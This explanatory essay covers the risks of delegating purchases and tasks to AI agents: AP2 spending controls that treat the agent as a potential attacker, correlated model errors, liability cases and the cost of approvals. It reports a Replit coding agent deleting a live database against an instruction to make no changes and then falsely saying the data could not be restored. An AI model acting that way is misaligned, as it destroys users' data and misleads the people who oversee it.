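AP2, a payment scheme that Google launched in 2025, already describes how such limits could work. Its rules cover purchases that the user approves directly and purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. In the second case, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase of running shoes for up to $120 would go roughly like this:

1. The agent writes down the conditions, including the $120 budget, and sends them to a separate approval screen. This screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model.
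2. The user checks the conditions and signs them digitally. The signed conditions name the agent that may use them and should expire as soon as practical.
3. The agent finds a pair for $110. The merchant signs the details of the sale, and the agent signs its acceptance.
4. The merchant checks the shoes against the user's conditions, and the company that provides the payment details checks the price. If everything matches, the payment goes through.

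If the shoes cost $130, the payment company must reject the purchase, whatever the agent's reasons. AP2 also requires ordinary code for these checks and treats the agent as "a potential attacker", a reasonable assumption when customers can mislead it. Unlike Knight's position limit, this limit is enforced by a company that must approve the payment.

Under AP2, the budget is part of the payment conditions, which go to the payment companies and not to the merchant. A seller who knew that the agent could spend $120 might charge exactly that. But the scheme doesn't check whether the shoes are worth the money. A pair worth $60 but priced at $110 would pass every check, so the buyer still faces adverse selection.

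AP2 also tries to stop an agent from using one permission for several purchases. The agent may present the conditions again only after receiving a rejection of its previous attempt. This rule depends on the agent obeying it, so a cautious payment company would count the purchases itself. A business would also need a limit on total spending, because an agent that may spend up to $120 at a time can still spend $12,000 by making 100 purchases under 100 separate permissions.

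### An agent that deleted a company's data

Agents can also make serious mistakes in tasks that don't involve payments. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, posted on X about an experiment with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

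Replit lacked a control that separated the live database from the copy the agent used for development. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and announced that Replit would separate the two automatically. Lemkin's instruction to stop making changes, like Knight's position limit, was clear but could not prevent the next action.

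Lemkin recovered his data, so the lasting damage was probably small. But if he had believed the agent's false claim about restoring it and started rebuilding the database by hand, the claim could have done more harm than the deletion. A company should therefore test its backups before giving an agent access, rather than ask the agent whether they work.

This was a single incident with an agent from 2025, and the public details come from a customer and the company that sold him the product. It shows that an agent with the wrong permissions can ignore an instruction, but not how often that happens.

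### When many companies use the same model

In the older cases, each company's mistakes mostly affected only its own decisions. Zillow's overlays, for example, raised Zillow's offers but not Opendoor's. Agents from different companies may run on the same language model and misread the same situation in the same way. OpenAI's Dots agents all ran on one model, GPT-6 Astra, at launch, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

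Different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

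Correlated errors matter most to whoever has to respond to all the decisions together. Suppose 100 shops order bread from one bakery, and each shop's order is typically wrong by 10 loaves. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the bakery's total is typically wrong by about 100 loaves. If the errors of every pair of shops have a correlation of 0.3, the total is typically wrong by about 550. If all the shops make exactly the same error, it is wrong by 1,000. No shop would see anything unusual in its own records, and each might have chosen the most accurate agent available.

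Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model of hiring, employers can make worse hires overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the separate methods it replaced. Separate methods make different mistakes, so one employer may recognise a good candidate whom another overlooked.

An agent is also less useful as a supervisor of another agent when both make the same errors, as happened with Claudius and its chief executive agent. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that choosing a supervisor from a different company would help, but less than one might hope. A check written in ordinary code is less likely to share the agent's errors.

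The risk that agents using the same model will act alike is so far mostly inferred from tests. Kim and colleagues used exam-style questions and a job-applicant screening task, not purchasing decisions. Two agents with the same model may also act differently because their instructions, data and budgets differ. A supplier could measure the problem by checking whether customers who use the same model change their orders at the same time, after allowing for seasons and other shared causes.

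One advantage of concentration is that a single fix can reach many users. Stripe's wallet serves agents from several companies, including Muse and xAI's Grok Bot, so Stripe could tighten a payment limit for all of them at once. A faulty update could spread just as widely. Stock exchanges can pause trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can pause ordinary purchasing by thousands of companies.

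### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

A company usually can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

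The case was about wrong information, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. But the tribunal's reasoning also fits an agent that quotes the wrong price or promises a refund. A business would struggle to argue that customers should check everything its agent tells them against another page of its website.

California has since barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, or that others share the blame.

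The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer for injuries, damaged property or lost personal data. It would not help a company whose agent ordered too much stock, because it protects individuals and does not cover purely financial losses. That company would have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier, so it should check what the contract covers before setting the agent's spending limit.

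For consumers, the hardest cases are purchases that the agent had permission to make but the user did not want. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a purchase by an agent that the cardholder chose and connected to the card may count as authorised. According to the AP2 documentation, it is unclear who is liable for an agent's transactions because the designers of current payment systems assumed that a person would start each one.

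Better records would settle some disputes. According to AP2, a card network could compare what the user signed with what the merchant sold. If the user allowed $120 and the merchant charged $130, the records would show that someone failed to enforce the limit. If the user asked for "good running shoes" and disliked the pair that arrived, the records would show only that the agent followed a vague instruction. AP2 provides the evidence but leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

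### Do famous failures give a misleading picture?

Zillow and Knight are well known because they lost so much money. If 1,000 companies automated a decision, and 990 gained $2 million each while 10 lost $100 million each, the group would gain $980 million overall. But the 10 losses would receive nearly all the attention, and someone who read only about those could conclude that automating the decision was a mistake.

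Studying only failures can also make a missing control look more important than it was. Before blaming a loss on the lack of a second reviewer, we would want to know how many successful companies also lacked one. If most of them did, the missing reviewer explains little. Project Vend has a similar problem, because Anthropic naturally chose memorable stories to publish.

These are good reasons not to use the famous cases to estimate how often automation fails, but weaker reasons to ignore how the failures happened. Investigators could trace how Knight's orders bypassed its position limit, and that explanation doesn't depend on how many other brokers' systems worked properly. The record also leaves out failures that were never made public. Zillow and Knight had to disclose their losses to investors or regulators, while a private company can write off unsold stock without announcing it.

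Another objection is that agents differ from the systems that failed. Neither bookseller's rule could detect that $23.7 million was an absurd price for a textbook, but a language model probably would. Agents can also use information that doesn't fit into a formula, such as an email about a late delivery. In the supply-chain games run by Long and colleagues, the best set-up, which used a small Qwen model, cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams. But context can also mislead agents. The newer agents had higher average costs with an accurate typhoon warning than without one, and Claudius accepted false information from anyone who sounded sure. An agent therefore probably needs fewer rules about absurd prices than the booksellers did, and more protection against false information.

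### The cost of delegating too little

Caution has drawbacks that the news rarely covers. At the car-parts retailer in the earlier override study, letting merchants overrule the software reduced profits. Safeguards can also make an agent too inconvenient to use. When PYMNTS tried Muse on three basic errands at its launch, Muse struggled with all of them. *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* attributes this to the set-up, which included sharing passwords through a secure link and connecting apps one at a time, and to a checkout that still failed. Merchants' fraud checks can also reject legitimate purchases.

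A company can estimate when requiring approval for an agent's purchases saves money. Suppose an employee takes two minutes to check a purchase, at a cost of $1.33, and 1% of the agent's purchases are mistakes. If the employee catches every mistake, approval saves money only when the average mistake costs more than $133. That threshold rises to about $267 if the employee catches half of them. For a $20 box of printer paper that the company can return, accepting an occasional mistake would be cheaper than checking every order.

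This calculation assumes that mistakes stay rare. A fault that makes an agent buy the same $20 box 10,000 times would cost $200,000, yet no single purchase would be large enough to need approval. The company could safely stop checking small purchases only if it also capped their total.
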